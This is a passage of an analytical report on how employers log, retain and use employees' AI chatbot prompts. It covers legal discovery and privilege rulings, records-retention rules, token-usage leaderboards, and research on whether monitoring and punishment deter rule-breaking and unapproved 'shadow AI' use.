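Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce millions of ChatGPT logs, including prompts and replies. She reasoned that anonymising the logs and restricting access to them would reduce the harm to privacy, and another judge upheld the order in January 2026. But she refused OpenAI's request for the New York Times' own AI logs, as Susskind explains. The newspaper would have had to review more than 80,000 entries, which Wang estimated would take over 1,300 hours and cost at least $1 million. She also found that the newspaper's logs had little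 bearing on the case's central issue. An employer could not argue that its logs were irrelevant if a former employee sued over being dismissed for something in them.

Such disputes are still uncommon in public records. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, September 2026) reported that The Washington Post had found 12 legal cases that used chat histories. The true number is probably higher, because most documents exchanged in discovery are never publicly filed.

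### Whether legal privilege protects a prompt

Two American doctrines let people withhold documents about their legal affairs. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, considered both in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. FBI agents arrested him, searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. Heppner had used Claude to outline his defence after learning he was the target of an investigation, and had later shared the results with his lawyers.

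Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read the documents. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim of privilege. The conversations were also not confidential, because the privacy policy for consumers allowed Anthropic to train on them and disclose them to others. It was less clear whether Heppner was seeking legal advice, but his lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. The work-product doctrine did not protect the documents either, because Heppner had prepared them on his own initiative and they did not reveal his lawyers' strategy.

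Other courts have been more protective. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) describes two civil cases in which people represented themselves. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan court refused to make Sohyon Warner hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. The court treated the material as work product and reasoned that because ChatGPT is a tool, using it did not disclose anything to an opponent. A Colorado court reached a similar result in *Morgan v. V2X*, although it made the plaintiff name the AI tool he had used. In June 2026 the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that a Texas court had also protected a ChatGPT consultation in a commercial dispute.

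Differences between the cases explain some of the conflict between these decisions. In a civil case, federal rules protect material that a party prepares personally, and people without lawyers have to prepare their own. Heppner had lawyers and faced criminal charges. But Rakoff also rejected an earlier New York decision that had applied work-product protection to a civil litigant's own material, so the courts do disagree.

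Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, argue that the ruling is flawed and threatens people who use AI for legal help. They ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would also lose privilege. The comparison is a good objection to Rakoff's point about confidentiality, since a translation service also receives the client's words. It is a weaker objection to his first point, because a translated letter still goes to a lawyer.

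The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists issues that *Heppner* left open, including AI tools that are not available to the public and prompts that a lawyer told the client to write. A company whose lawyers direct staff to use its licensed assistant, under terms that forbid training on its data, is in a much better position than Heppner was, but an employee who uses the same assistant to plan a claim against the company is not. Even if a court later protected the employee's conversation, the employer might already have read it.

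Missing prompts can also cause trouble. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a case in which an expert witness's team used AI to choose the documents she would review. The judge held that the rules required disclosure of the team's prompts because they were part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record of them.

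### Officials' prompts

Outsiders can obtain public employees' prompts without a lawsuit. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain ChatGPT conversations from Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The same year, a reporter in Washington State obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham.

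American federal agencies may keep much less. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), using an AI tool does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt probably becomes a record if an agency saves it in its own system and staff circulate it or use it for official business. Research questions that an employee never uses probably do not become records. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) was much broader and told system owners to retain all user interactions, including prompts, as official records.

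The guidance gives an example of a monitoring log whose purpose changes. An agency keeps an audit trail of everything its staff do on its AI platform. Storing the trail does not make it a federal record. But when the security department suspects an employee of misuse, copies that employee's trail and uses it in an investigation, the copy becomes a federal record, which the agency may destroy only under an approved schedule.

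The rule for unused research is sensible, because agencies have never had to keep every rough note. But an official could test arguments with a chatbot for a week and save only the final memo. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that create no records of their AI use effectively shield their decisions from oversight. The guidance does not determine what the public can request under freedom of information law, but a prompt that nobody had to keep may be deleted before anyone requests it.

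### Rules that require deletion and rules that forbid it

The GDPR requires employers to delete personal data when they no longer need it for their stated purpose, but it doesn't set a fixed time limit. In its 2024 guidance, Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, treats 21 days as the normal limit for email metadata that mail servers log automatically, such as the sender, recipient and time of each message. An employer that routinely keeps these logs for longer generally needs an agreement with staff representatives or permission from the labour inspectorate. The Garante first proposed seven days, then extended the limit after a public consultation.

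In 2025 the Garante fined the Lombardy regional government €50,000, partly because it kept email metadata for 90 days and web logs for a year without such an agreement. The guidance does not cover AI tools, but an employer that kept a year of data on who used a chatbot, and when, would have trouble explaining why looser rules should apply.

Financial firms can be penalized for keeping too few records. American brokerages must keep communications about their business for at least three years. Since 2021, US regulators have imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on financial firms whose staff discussed business on WhatsApp and other channels that the firms did not archive. In the EU, investment firms must keep records of communications about client orders for five years, or up to seven if a regulator asks. These rules plainly cover a letter to a client that an adviser drafted with AI, and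 after fines of that size, a cautious firm will probably keep the prompts too.

American companies outside finance now have a reason to keep AI records too. On 3 December 2026 the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who assess companies' compliance programmes. In *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, Robinson (2026) writes that prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions people gave an AI system and what the system then did.

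The DOJ guidance mentions zero data retention, in which the AI provider does not store prompts or replies after processing them. Prosecutors are to consider whether choosing it was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) notes that the guidance creates no new legal duties and requires no particular way of keeping records. Even so, a company's lawyers may advise keeping more records, because prosecutors can give credit for a programme that caught misconduct early, and a company without records will find it hard to show that its programme did so.

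A company that operates in both New York and Milan can come fairly close to satisfying everybody by choosing which records it keeps. The Justice Department's questions largely concern what AI agents did and who authorised them. The company can answer many of these with a log of an agent's actions and approvals, without keeping the text of employees' everyday conversations. It would also need to keep the instructions that set an agent to work, which are harder to leave out.

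### Usage logs as performance targets

Employers used to search web logs for people who spent too long online, but some now look for people who use AI too little. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that performance reviews would include questions about AI use. That August Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who, without a good reason, had not started using AI coding tools.

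The simplest way to measure use is to count tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models process. A Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 workers by the tokens they used, according to Fortune (2026). The total exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million per worker. Nobody reads or writes that much in a month, so most of the tokens must have come from agents working through code and documents. Neither Meta's chief executive nor its head of technology was in the top 250. The leaderboard came down after the press reported on it.

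Amazon told its staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several employees told the Financial Times that they thought managers watched the figures anyway. HCAMag's *Amazon workers are gaming the AI leaderboard. HR built it* describes employees using an internal AI tool to run unnecessary tasks to raise their scores, which staff call "tokenmaxxing". Amazon may have kept its promise, but employees had no way to check, so the measure still distorted their behaviour.

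Fear of a low score can have the same effect as ambition. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes a software engineer at Microsoft who did not care about reaching the top of the company's leaderboard but did not want to be seen using too few tokens. Some of Microsoft's most senior engineers, who had previously written little code, were in the top five. They may have found a productive way to use agents, but the token count can't show whether they had.

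*Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, from DORA, a research programme on software teams, credits leaderboards with prompting employees to change how they approach their work, but warns that activity counts alone give too little context to judge performance. Maurer (2026), in *‘Tokenmaxxing’ Offers HR a Valuable Lesson About Metrics*, concludes that staff will often optimise for the number when a company measures activity instead of results. Leddy (2026), in *Should AI Usage Be a Standalone Employee Performance Metric?*, lists the rising cost of AI models among the reasons companies are reconsidering the push for maximum use.

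Targets can also make the log less useful for its original purpose. Suppose the imaginary insurer set a target and its staff responded by sending 100,000 pointless prompts a day on top of the usual 200,000. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would produce another 1,000 false alerts a day, and the security team would have to check them to find the real leaks.

Counting AI use by department instead of by person would avoid most of these problems. An employer could still judge individuals by their work, as it presumably did before it counted tokens.

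### Thirty days, one year or seven years

The insurer still has to decide how long to keep what it stores. Suppose its 20,000 employees each write the usual ten prompts a day, 250 days a year, and it logs the full text. Of these prompts, 0.1% are sensitive. A tenth of the staff leave every year and are replaced. The last row uses the cost of about $12.50 an entry from the New York Times dispute, and assumes that the employee worked there throughout.

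| | 30 days | One year | Seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in storage | 4.2 million | 50 million | 350 million |
| Prompts with sensitive data | 4,200 | 50,000 | 350,000 |
| Former employees in the log | About 160 | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Cost for lawyers to review one employee's prompts | About $2,600 | About $31,000 | About $219,000 |

Thirty days is long enough to investigate a scanner's alert, an agent that deleted a folder, or a client's question about last week, but too short for problems that surface slowly. BT's investigators searched chats from 1 October to 9 January. Under a 30-day limit they would have found nothing from before about 10 December, which the people BT dismissed might reasonably have preferred.

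A year of stored prompts would also let the insurer respond to most discrimination complaints. An American employee usually has 180 or 300 days to file one with the federal government, depending on the state, so the relevant conversations would normally still exist. A year also covers a full appraisal cycle, so a manager who wanted to build a case against someone would have everything that person had asked the chatbot since their last review.

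Keeping logs for seven years would cover most contract claims in England, where the limit is usually six years. It would also meet the longest retention period an EU regulator can require for communications about client orders. But it would preserve the questions of 14,000 former employees, who cannot easily object. A thief who copied the log would get 350,000 prompts containing sensitive data, over 80 times as many as under the 30-day limit. Few everyday prompts are useful enough after seven years to justify these risks.

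The insurer would do better to set separate retention periods for different kinds of data. It could delete conversation text after 30 days, keep scanner flags and agents' actions for a year, and keep prompts longer only where staff give regulated advice. In Italy it should assume that even usage metadata needs a shorter period or an agreement with staff representatives. These limits must also apply to copies, because deleting a chat in ChatGPT will not remove it from an outside archive that has already collected it. A December 2025 update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) announced log files that nobody can alter.

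If a client threatened to sue over work by ten employees, the insurer would have to stop deleting those employees' relevant prompts. Keeping all their prompts would add about 25,000 a year, compared with 50 million for the whole company. Stopping deletion would not bring back prompts that were already gone, so the insurer would have to act as soon as it expected the claim.

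## Whether policies and monitoring change behaviour

Employers spend money and lose goodwill on rules, logs and disciplinary hearings, which is hard to justify if staff then behave as they did before. Researchers have studied for more than 20 years whether such measures change how employees browse the web and handle data, mostly by asking employees what they would do. The few who followed staff at real companies found that monitoring alone worked briefly and that actual punishment worked better, but none tracked an effect for longer than about four months.

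### The deterrence model

Deterrence theory assumes that an employee tempted to break a rule compares the gain with the expected punishment. In the simplest version, the expected punishment is the probability of being punished multiplied by the severity of the punishment. Researchers have studied the speed of punishment much less than its probability or severity.

Suppose an employee could save an hour, which they value at £20, by pasting a client's file into an unapproved chatbot. They think there is a 1 in 500 chance of getting a written warning, which they would pay £5,000 to avoid. The expected cost is £10, so they paste the file. Doubling either the probability or the severity of the penalty would raise the expected cost to £20 and leave the employee indifferent. Severity is much easier for the employer to raise, because it can threaten a harsher penalty by rewriting a sentence in its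 policy. Raising the probability takes detection, investigation and managers who are willing to act.

The model also depends on what employees believe. A scanner that catches 95% of client numbers won't deter employees who haven't heard of it or who know it doesn't cover their phones.

Specific deterrence is the effect of a punishment on the person who receives it, and general deterrence is its effect on others who hear about it. Many researchers also measure shame and informal sanctions, such as losing colleagues' respect.

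A rival explanation is neutralization, the idea that people find an excuse before they break a rule, which the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza proposed in 1957. If they are right, a harsher penalty may do little, because an employee who has decided that "this doesn't really count" may never think about the penalty. In that case, an employer would do better to rebut the excuse.

### Intentions, self-reports and logs

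Researchers measure compliance by asking employees what they would do, asking what they already do, or examining records of what they did. Siponen and Vance (2010), in *Neutralization*, used the first method. They gave employees in Finland short stories about workers who broke security rules and asked how likely they would be to do the same.

One story is close to today's worry about employees putting confidential data into chatbots. While travelling, a manager named Pekka needs to analyse a database of customers' names, credit card numbers and purchases. Company policy strictly forbids copying such data to an unencrypted USB drive, and Pekka knows that a colleague was recently reprimanded for doing so. But he expects to save the company a lot of time and money, so he copies it anyway.

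People may answer such questions more honestly than they would confess to their own violations. But they answer without the risks and deadlines they would face at work, and most would like to think well of themselves, so their answers may not match what they would do. Respondents may also differ from their colleagues. *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations* (Vance, Siponen and Straub, 2020), a later study in one multinational company, drew on 615 responses to an invitation that the company estimated 5,000 employees had seen. Employees who ignore notices on the company intranet may well ignore its security rules too. Early and late respondents gave similar answers about their intentions, which is some reassurance, but employees who never replied could still differ from both groups.

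Self-reports of actual conduct have similar problems, plus faulty memory, and asking about conduct instead of intentions can reverse a result. *Seeing the forest and the trees* (Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, 2017) pooled 25 studies of compliance with security policies. Twenty-one measured intentions and five measured what employees said they already did, with one study measuring both. Employees who expected rewards for complying reported more compliance in studies of current conduct (0.19) but less in studies of intentions (−0.27).

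Network logs avoid these problems, but few researchers have used them. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* lists 53 empirical studies published from 2000 to 2022, found by searching for research on deterrence and employee compliance. By its classification, 49 relied entirely on employees' self-reports and only two used company records. Only one of the 53 examined whether an effect lasted.

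Company logs rarely cover personal phones, so an employee who stops browsing on the office computer and takes out a phone looks the same in the logs as one who has gone back to work. The logs also can't show whether a visit to a shopping site was for work.

### What surveys found about sanctions

The best-known survey in this field, by D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009), covered 269 computer users at eight companies. Employees who knew about their employer's security policies, training and monitoring were less inclined to misuse its systems. Those aware of monitoring expected punishment to be more likely and more severe. The expected severity of punishment mattered more than its expected likelihood.

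The pooled results suggest the opposite. Cram and colleagues found that compliance had a correlation of 0.41 with expected detection but only 0.11 with the severity of punishment. Squaring a correlation gives a rough measure of how much of the difference between people it accounts for. By this measure, expected detection accounted for about 17% of the differences in compliance and severity for about 1%.

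Part of this disagreement arises because Cram and colleagues included only studies of compliance, leaving out studies of misuse such as that of D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta. People who deliberately misuse a system may think about the penalty more than people who forget to follow a procedure. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* reports that a larger 2019 version by the same three researchers, covering 95 papers, put the effects of detection and severity between 0.30 and 0.50. Severity therefore probably matters more than the early figure suggested, though the evidence still comes from answers to questionnaires.

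In the 2017 analysis, severity correlated at 0.29 with compliance when researchers asked about security policy in general, but at only 0.04 when they asked about a specific rule, such as keeping antivirus software up to date. A rule against pasting client data into a chatbot is also specific, so severity may have little bearing on whether employees follow it.

Some studies found that harsh penalties could backfire. Li and colleagues (2010) reported that severe sanctions deterred only employees with very weak personal objections to misusing the internet. Among the rest, harsher sanctions lowered the intention to comply. This may be because people who already meant to behave resent the threat. The difference is a serious problem for a company-wide policy, which has to address both groups in the same words.

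The survey closest to the topic of shadow AI was about shadow IT, meaning software and services that staff use for work without their employer's approval. Silic and colleagues (2017) found that neither formal punishment nor colleagues' disapproval nor shame reduced people's intention to use it. Most shadow IT helps people do their jobs, as shadow AI does, so this is a bad sign for employers that hope to stop shadow AI by threatening punishment.

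### Excuses that predict rule-breaking

Siponen and Vance asked employees how far they agreed with six kinds of excuse, and how likely they were to act like a person in a story who broke a rule. The table shows how strongly agreement with each excuse correlated with the intention to break the rule. The last row gives the correlation for expected punishment by the employer.

| Belief | What the employee thinks | Correlation with intention | Share of differences explained |
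|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to higher loyalties | Getting the job done matters more than the rule | 0.66 | 44% |
| Defence of necessity | I was in a hurry or had no real choice | 0.57 | 32% |
| Metaphor of the ledger | My good work makes up for an occasional violation | 0.55 | 30% |
| Denial of injury | Nobody came to any harm | 0.53 | 28% |
| Condemnation of the condemners | The rule is unreasonable | 0.45 | 20% |
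| Denial of responsibility | I didn't know or understand the rule | 0.34 | 12% |
| Expected formal sanctions | I would probably get into serious trouble | −0.28 | 8% |

The shares overlap, so they cannot be added together. When Siponen and Vance put excuses and sanctions into the same statistical model, the effect of sanctions was no longer significant.

This result is easy to overrate. Agreeing that it is all right to break a policy to get a job done is close to saying that you would do what Pekka did, so a strong correlation between the two answers is not surprising. Every story also included an excuse for breaking the policy, since the employee expected to save the company time. Siponen and Vance tested whether using one questionnaire for everything had inflated the links and found no sign that it had, but they acknowledged that researchers increasingly doubt one of the tests they used.

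Putting both explanations into one model can also hide part of the effect of punishment. If the fear of getting caught makes people give up their excuses, the resulting change will appear in the model as an effect of excuses. Khansa, Kuem and colleagues (2017) found such a connection in *To Cyberloaf or Not to Cyberloaf*. They surveyed people twice, a month apart, and in the second survey asked them to assume that their employer had just announced controls on personal web use. In the first survey, people's intentions depended mostly on their own habits and what their colleagues did. Excuses and perceived risk mattered only in the second. An announcement may therefore make people think about a habit they had never questioned, and some will respond by looking for a justification.

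The follow-up by Vance and colleagues, with employees in 48 countries, repeated the main finding but ranked the factors differently. Expected punishment and colleagues' disapproval had no significant effect on intentions once other beliefs were in the model. Excuses raised the intention to break a rule (0.20), and believing that rule-breaking was wrong lowered that intention more (−0.47). Colleagues' disapproval mattered more to people who put the group's interests before their own.

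In a small randomized test, Vance and colleagues also told some participants, but not others, that the person in the story knew the act broke company policy. This made no significant difference to whether participants said they would do the same. That is discouraging for employers that rely on reminding staff that a rule exists. A reminder that explains whose data is at risk might work better because it gives people a reason to think the act is wrong, but Vance and colleagues did not test that.

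### What happened to web use at real companies

The most useful evidence on punishment comes from Hensel and Kacprzak (2021), who analysed nine months of records from a monitoring system that covered 230 employees. The organisation first reminded staff that it could punish personal web use, but cyberloafing did not change significantly. It later punished some of the employees who had broken the rules. Cyberloafing then fell by 41% among those it had punished and by 24% among those it had not. Both reductions lasted for the remaining three months of data.

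The 24% fall among unpunished employees may matter more than the 41% fall among punished ones, because an employer punishes only a few people. For example, if the employer had punished 10 of the 230 employees, those ten might each have spent ten hours a week on personal browsing, and the other 220 two hours each. The fall among the ten would then have saved 41 hours a week, and the fall among the rest about 106.

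Hensel and Kacprzak suggested that the reminder failed because staff had already broken the rules without consequences. Employees could reasonably trust years of experience over a single message. The same explanation would apply to a company that announces a strict AI policy after a year of letting employees use whatever AI tools they liked.

The study had no comparison group, so something else, such as a busy season, could have reduced browsing at the same time. This is less likely because unpunished employees who were closer to the punished ones in the organisation's structure changed more than those further away, and a busy season would not normally produce that pattern. The 41% is less reliable than the 24%, because if the organisation picked the heaviest users in a bad month, some of them would probably have cut down anyway.

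Monitoring without punishment worked less well at a software company in Portugal. *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees’ Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior* (Jiang, Siponen and colleagues, 2024) found that cyberloafing fell after the company introduced internet monitoring, and employees worried more about punishment and their online privacy. Four months later the reduction had disappeared. It lasted only about a month, probably because staff realised that no serious penalties were coming, according to *Discipline Employees for Wasting Time Online?* (2024), a summary from Culverhouse College of Business, part of the university where one of the researchers works.

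Organizational citizenship behaviour, which means useful things employees do although nobody requires them, such as speaking well of the company to outsiders or protecting its property, also fell after monitoring began and was slower to recover. The part directed at the company was still lower four months later. Culverhouse College of Business concludes that the harm outweighs the potential gain. That conclusion is too strong, because nobody put a monetary value on either. But the loss could be expensive for an employer worried about leaks, because reporting your own mistaken upload is this kind of behaviour, and the report may be the only way the company finds out.

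The two studies are not strong enough evidence to conclude that punishment has lasting effects and monitoring does not. Hensel and Kacprzak's data stopped three months after the punishment, and Jiang and colleagues found the effect of monitoring gone at four months. Nobody knows whether browsing at the first organisation rose again a few weeks after the records ended.

Surveys give some support to the idea that monitoring needs to be backed by punishment. Zoghbi-Manrique-de-Lara and Olivares-Mesa (2010), in *Bringing cyber loafers back on the right track*, surveyed university staff who worked mainly at computers. Monitoring and a supervisor sitting nearby deterred cyberloafing only together, and only when staff also feared punishment. Ugrin and Pearson (2013) found that deterrence also depended on the activity. The threat of either dismissal or detection alone discouraged viewing pornography,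 shopping and managing personal finances. To discourage personal email and social networking, employers had to combine the two threats and actively enforce them, perhaps because employees doubt that they would be dismissed for something everybody does.

### What a filter's records can show

Glassman, Prosch and Shao (2015), in *To monitor or not to monitor*, had the richest records of any of these studies, more than 34 million web requests over 180 days in 2011. They came from a mid-sized company in the western United States that processed fruit and vegetables, sold farm chemicals and ran a corporate office. Its filter treated sites in four ways:

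- Staff could always open approved work sites.
- The filter blocked sites that the company considered harmful or unproductive, and explained why.
- For doubtful sites, such as shopping, it asked whether the visit was for work. Answering yes opened the site for five minutes, after which the filter asked again.
- For leisure sites, it offered ten minutes at a time, up to 90 minutes a day.

Glassman and colleagues compared visits to approved work sites with filter interventions across 202 accounts. Employees who met more interventions also made more work visits. The link was strongest when the filter asked employees to confirm that a visit was for work (0.41), followed by blocking (0.24) and the daily allowance (0.18). The researchers concluded that asking for confirmation was the most effective method, perhaps because it treated employees as adults who could decide for themselves.

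The data does not support such a firm conclusion. The company's filter ran throughout the study, so there is no earlier period to compare it with and no figure for how much personal browsing fell. Somebody who spends the whole day online will visit more work sites and get more questions from the filter, even if the filter has no effect on them. An insurance clerk in the corporate office probably did both more often than someone on a packing line. Glassman and colleagues could add age, length of service and part of the company for only 100 accounts, and none of these measures how much of a job is done online.

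The results also varied within the company. Blocking had no significant link with work visits in one business unit, and the daily allowance had no significant link with them in the rest of the company. Managers said the unit had a different management style, but with only 30 people in that group, the variation could also be due to chance.

The filter's records are more informative about how people respond when asked whether a visit is for work. On average, each account had about 1,960 records of the question, and in about 610 of them (31%) the employee did not go on to the site. The true share may have been higher, because a single yes opened the site for five minutes and may have produced several records. Employees claimed a work purpose most often for shopping sites. Some of those claims were surely true, since the company had to buy supplies, but there was no automatic check. Glassman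 and colleagues thought false claims were uncommon because the company had previously reprimanded people for misusing the question.

The researchers also removed the most active accounts because they belonged to IT staff and executives whose traffic bypassed the filter. An employer that exempts its executives from a prompt scanner would have the same gap in its monitoring, and executives handle some of the company's most sensitive information.

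The table compares the three field studies.

| Study | What the employer did | Change in personal web use | How long it lasted | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hensel and Kacprzak | Reminded staff about punishment | No significant change | Not applicable | No other effect reported |
| Hensel and Kacprzak | Punished some rule-breakers | Down 41% among them, 24% among others | At least three months | Larger fall among their closer colleagues |
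| Jiang and colleagues | Introduced monitoring | Fell | Gone within four months, perhaps after one | Less voluntary effort for the company |
| Glassman and colleagues | Blocked, questioned and rationed | Unknown, as there was no earlier period | Unknown | More work visits by people who met the filter more often |

None of these results shows what replaced the lost browsing. Employees may have spent some of the 24% working and moved some of it to their phones, and an employer that cares about wasted time benefits only from the extra work.

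### Evidence that monitoring does harm

The two large meta-analyses of electronic monitoring, by Siegel, König and Lazar and by Ravid, White and colleagues, found that monitored workers performed no better on average and were slightly more stressed. Siegel, König and Lazar also found a small positive correlation (0.09) between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour (conduct that harms the employer, such as deliberately working slowly). Monitoring explains only about 1% of the differences between people in either stress or counterproductive behaviour.

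A correlation of 0.11 explains only about one per cent of the variation in stress, but it can affect many people in a large company. If an employer monitored 10,000 of its staff and left another 10,000 unmonitored, most people would notice no difference. Yet about 5,400 of the monitored employees would have above-average stress, compared with about 4,600 of the others.

Correlations like these cannot show that monitoring caused the harm. Companies with a theft problem are more likely to install monitoring, so the bad behaviour may have come first. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two explanations in *Stripped of Agency*. They first surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that the monitored ones were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions and steal office equipment. They then gave about 200 other employees tasks and a chance to cheat.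 The half who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more than the rest.

Random assignment rules out the theft-problem explanation for the second result. Thiel and colleagues argue that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct, as if that responsibility had passed to the monitoring system. But the participants couldn't lose their jobs, and someone who cheats on a short task for a researcher may be much more careful with an employer who has just dismissed a colleague. The experiment also measured behaviour on only one occasion, so it can't show whether people adjust to being monitored.

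These findings are compatible with the fall in browsing that Hensel and Kacprzak observed. Punishment can reduce the conduct that an employer records while resentment increases conduct that goes unrecorded. Something similar happened at the Portuguese company, where staff browsed less for a while but did less for the company for longer. Researchers have rarely looked for such side effects. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* classifies only two of the 53 studies as having done so. In one, people browsed less but felt less loyal to their employer. In the other, monitoring was associated with more abuse of the company's own computers.

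An employer that logs prompts to trace leaks can fairly discount an average effect of zero on performance, because it never expected the log to make people work faster. A log might also prevent one disastrous leak in five years, which a study of everyday conduct would almost certainly miss. But these points concern only the benefits of logging. An employer that logs everybody to catch a rare event imposes the stress of monitoring on everybody, whether or not anyone ever tries to steal the client list.

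### Testing a rule on AI use

All 53 studies appeared by 2022, before chatbots became common at work, and the employees in the three field studies were browsing the web. Later research on excuses and punishment still relied on questionnaires. *The Nexus Between Sanctions and Neutralization in Information Security* (2025) surveyed 246 British employees about their intentions regarding removable storage devices and unsafe links. Applying these findings to AI tools requires some guesswork, so a large employer would be sensible to test its own rule before relying on it.

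The imaginary insurer with 20,000 employees could do so while it introduced its prompt scanner. It would choose half of its teams at random to see a warning before they sent a flagged prompt. In the other teams, the scanner would record the same types of data without showing a warning. Staff representatives would have to agree, and all staff would need to know that the scanner was running. The test would be defensible only on the licensed assistant, whose provider has agreed to protect client files, because the insurer should not let files go to an unapproved chatbot for the sake of an experiment.

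The insurer would have to be careful about what it counted. Its staff send 200 sensitive prompts a day, so each half of the company would normally send 2,000 in a month of 20 working days. Suppose the warning persuaded people to remove the sensitive data from 600 of these, a fall of 30%. At the scanner's error rates in the earlier example, each group would also produce about 20,000 false alarms a month. If staff sent the wrongly flagged prompts unchanged, the log would show this:

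| | Teams without a warning | Teams with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive prompts sent | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Of these, flagged by the scanner | 1,900 | 1,330 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 19,980 | 19,980 |
| Total in the log | 21,880 | 21,310 |

The total would fall by less than 3%, and a manager looking at it would wrongly conclude that the warning had failed. A manager could just as easily conclude that a useless warning had worked. If staff got tired of warnings and reworded harmless prompts to avoid them, the total would drop sharply without any improvement in safety. The insurer could avoid both mistakes by having the software check each flagged number against its client list, which would remove most false alarms without anyone reading a prompt.

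It would also need to count all prompts in each group, as in its test of full logging, because a fall in every kind of prompt could mean that staff had started using AI on their phones instead.

The Portuguese result suggests that a test ending after the first month might measure the warning when it is most effective. The insurer should therefore keep the two groups separate for at least four months and compare them again at the end. By then, employees would have seen many false alarms and would know whether anything happened to colleagues who ignored a real one.

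## Why employees use unapproved AI tools

A warning built into a licensed assistant reaches only the people who use that assistant. Many employees use unapproved tools instead, or use both. Employers need to know why employees do this before they respond, because staff who have no approved tool and staff who dislike the one they have will react differently to the same ban.

### Unapproved software and phones before AI

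Employees installed their own software and signed up for online services long before chatbots existed. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) summarises research on this older problem, known as shadow IT. Staff needed tools faster than their IT departments could supply them, and few meant any harm. A review of 107 studies concluded that heads of IT vastly underestimated how common shadow IT was.

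Personal phones followed a similar course. Many companies first kept them off their networks, then allowed them with conditions, partly because bans were hard to enforce and partly because staff with email on their phones answered it in the evening. IBM began letting staff use their own devices in 2010. MIT Technology Review reported in 2012 that IBM set up each phone so that the company could erase its contents remotely, banned the file-sharing service Dropbox and gave staff an IBM-run alternative to Apple's iCloud. IBM also turned off Apple's voice assistant, Siri, because it worried that employees' spoken questions might be stored, just as employers now worry about AI prompts.

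IBM's head of IT said that letting staff use personal phones on the job had saved no money and had created new work, because the phones were full of software that IBM did not control. Employees accepted that their employer could wipe a phone holding their family photographs. Some also paid their own phone bills until a California appeals court ruled in 2014 that employers must reimburse a reasonable share of the bill when staff have to use personal phones for work calls. A company that expects staff to use AI but leaves them to buy their own subscriptions could face a similar claim in California.

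Managed access did not end unapproved use either. 1Password's *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025), a survey report from a company that sells password and access software, found that 52% of employees had downloaded work apps without IT approval. Most of the reasons they gave concerned convenience and productivity. Only 4% said they hadn't known they needed to ask, so reminding people of the rule would change little.

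Companies sometimes keep unapproved software after they discover it. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 such systems. The companies phased out or replaced some of them and kept others under the control of either the IT department or the business unit that had adopted them. A company can make the same choice about a chatbot, but only after it learns that staff are using it.

### How many employees use unapproved AI

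In surveys from 2025 and early 2026, estimates of the share of staff who use unapproved AI range from about a fifth to 59%. BlackFog (2026) and the security news site Cybernews reported two of the highest figures, while 1Password's was much lower. Lenovo's *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled* gave a range. People also cite *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a university study by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), as evidence of shadow AI, but it measured something else.

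| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews | 1,003 employed American adults, August 2025 | Workers using AI tools their employer has not approved | 59% | Security news |
| BlackFog | 2,000 staff at British and American firms with over 500 employees, November 2025 | The same | 49% | Software against data theft |
| 1Password | 5,200 desk workers in six countries, 1,901 of them in IT or security | Employees who have used AI applications their company did not buy or approve | 27% | Password and access software |
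| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time staff at firms with 1,000 or more employees, in 12 countries, winter 2025–26 | Workers using AI outside the IT department's oversight | 20% to 33% | Computers and device security |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees in 47 countries | AI users who have broken their employer's rules on AI | 44% | KPMG, a part funder, advises on AI governance |

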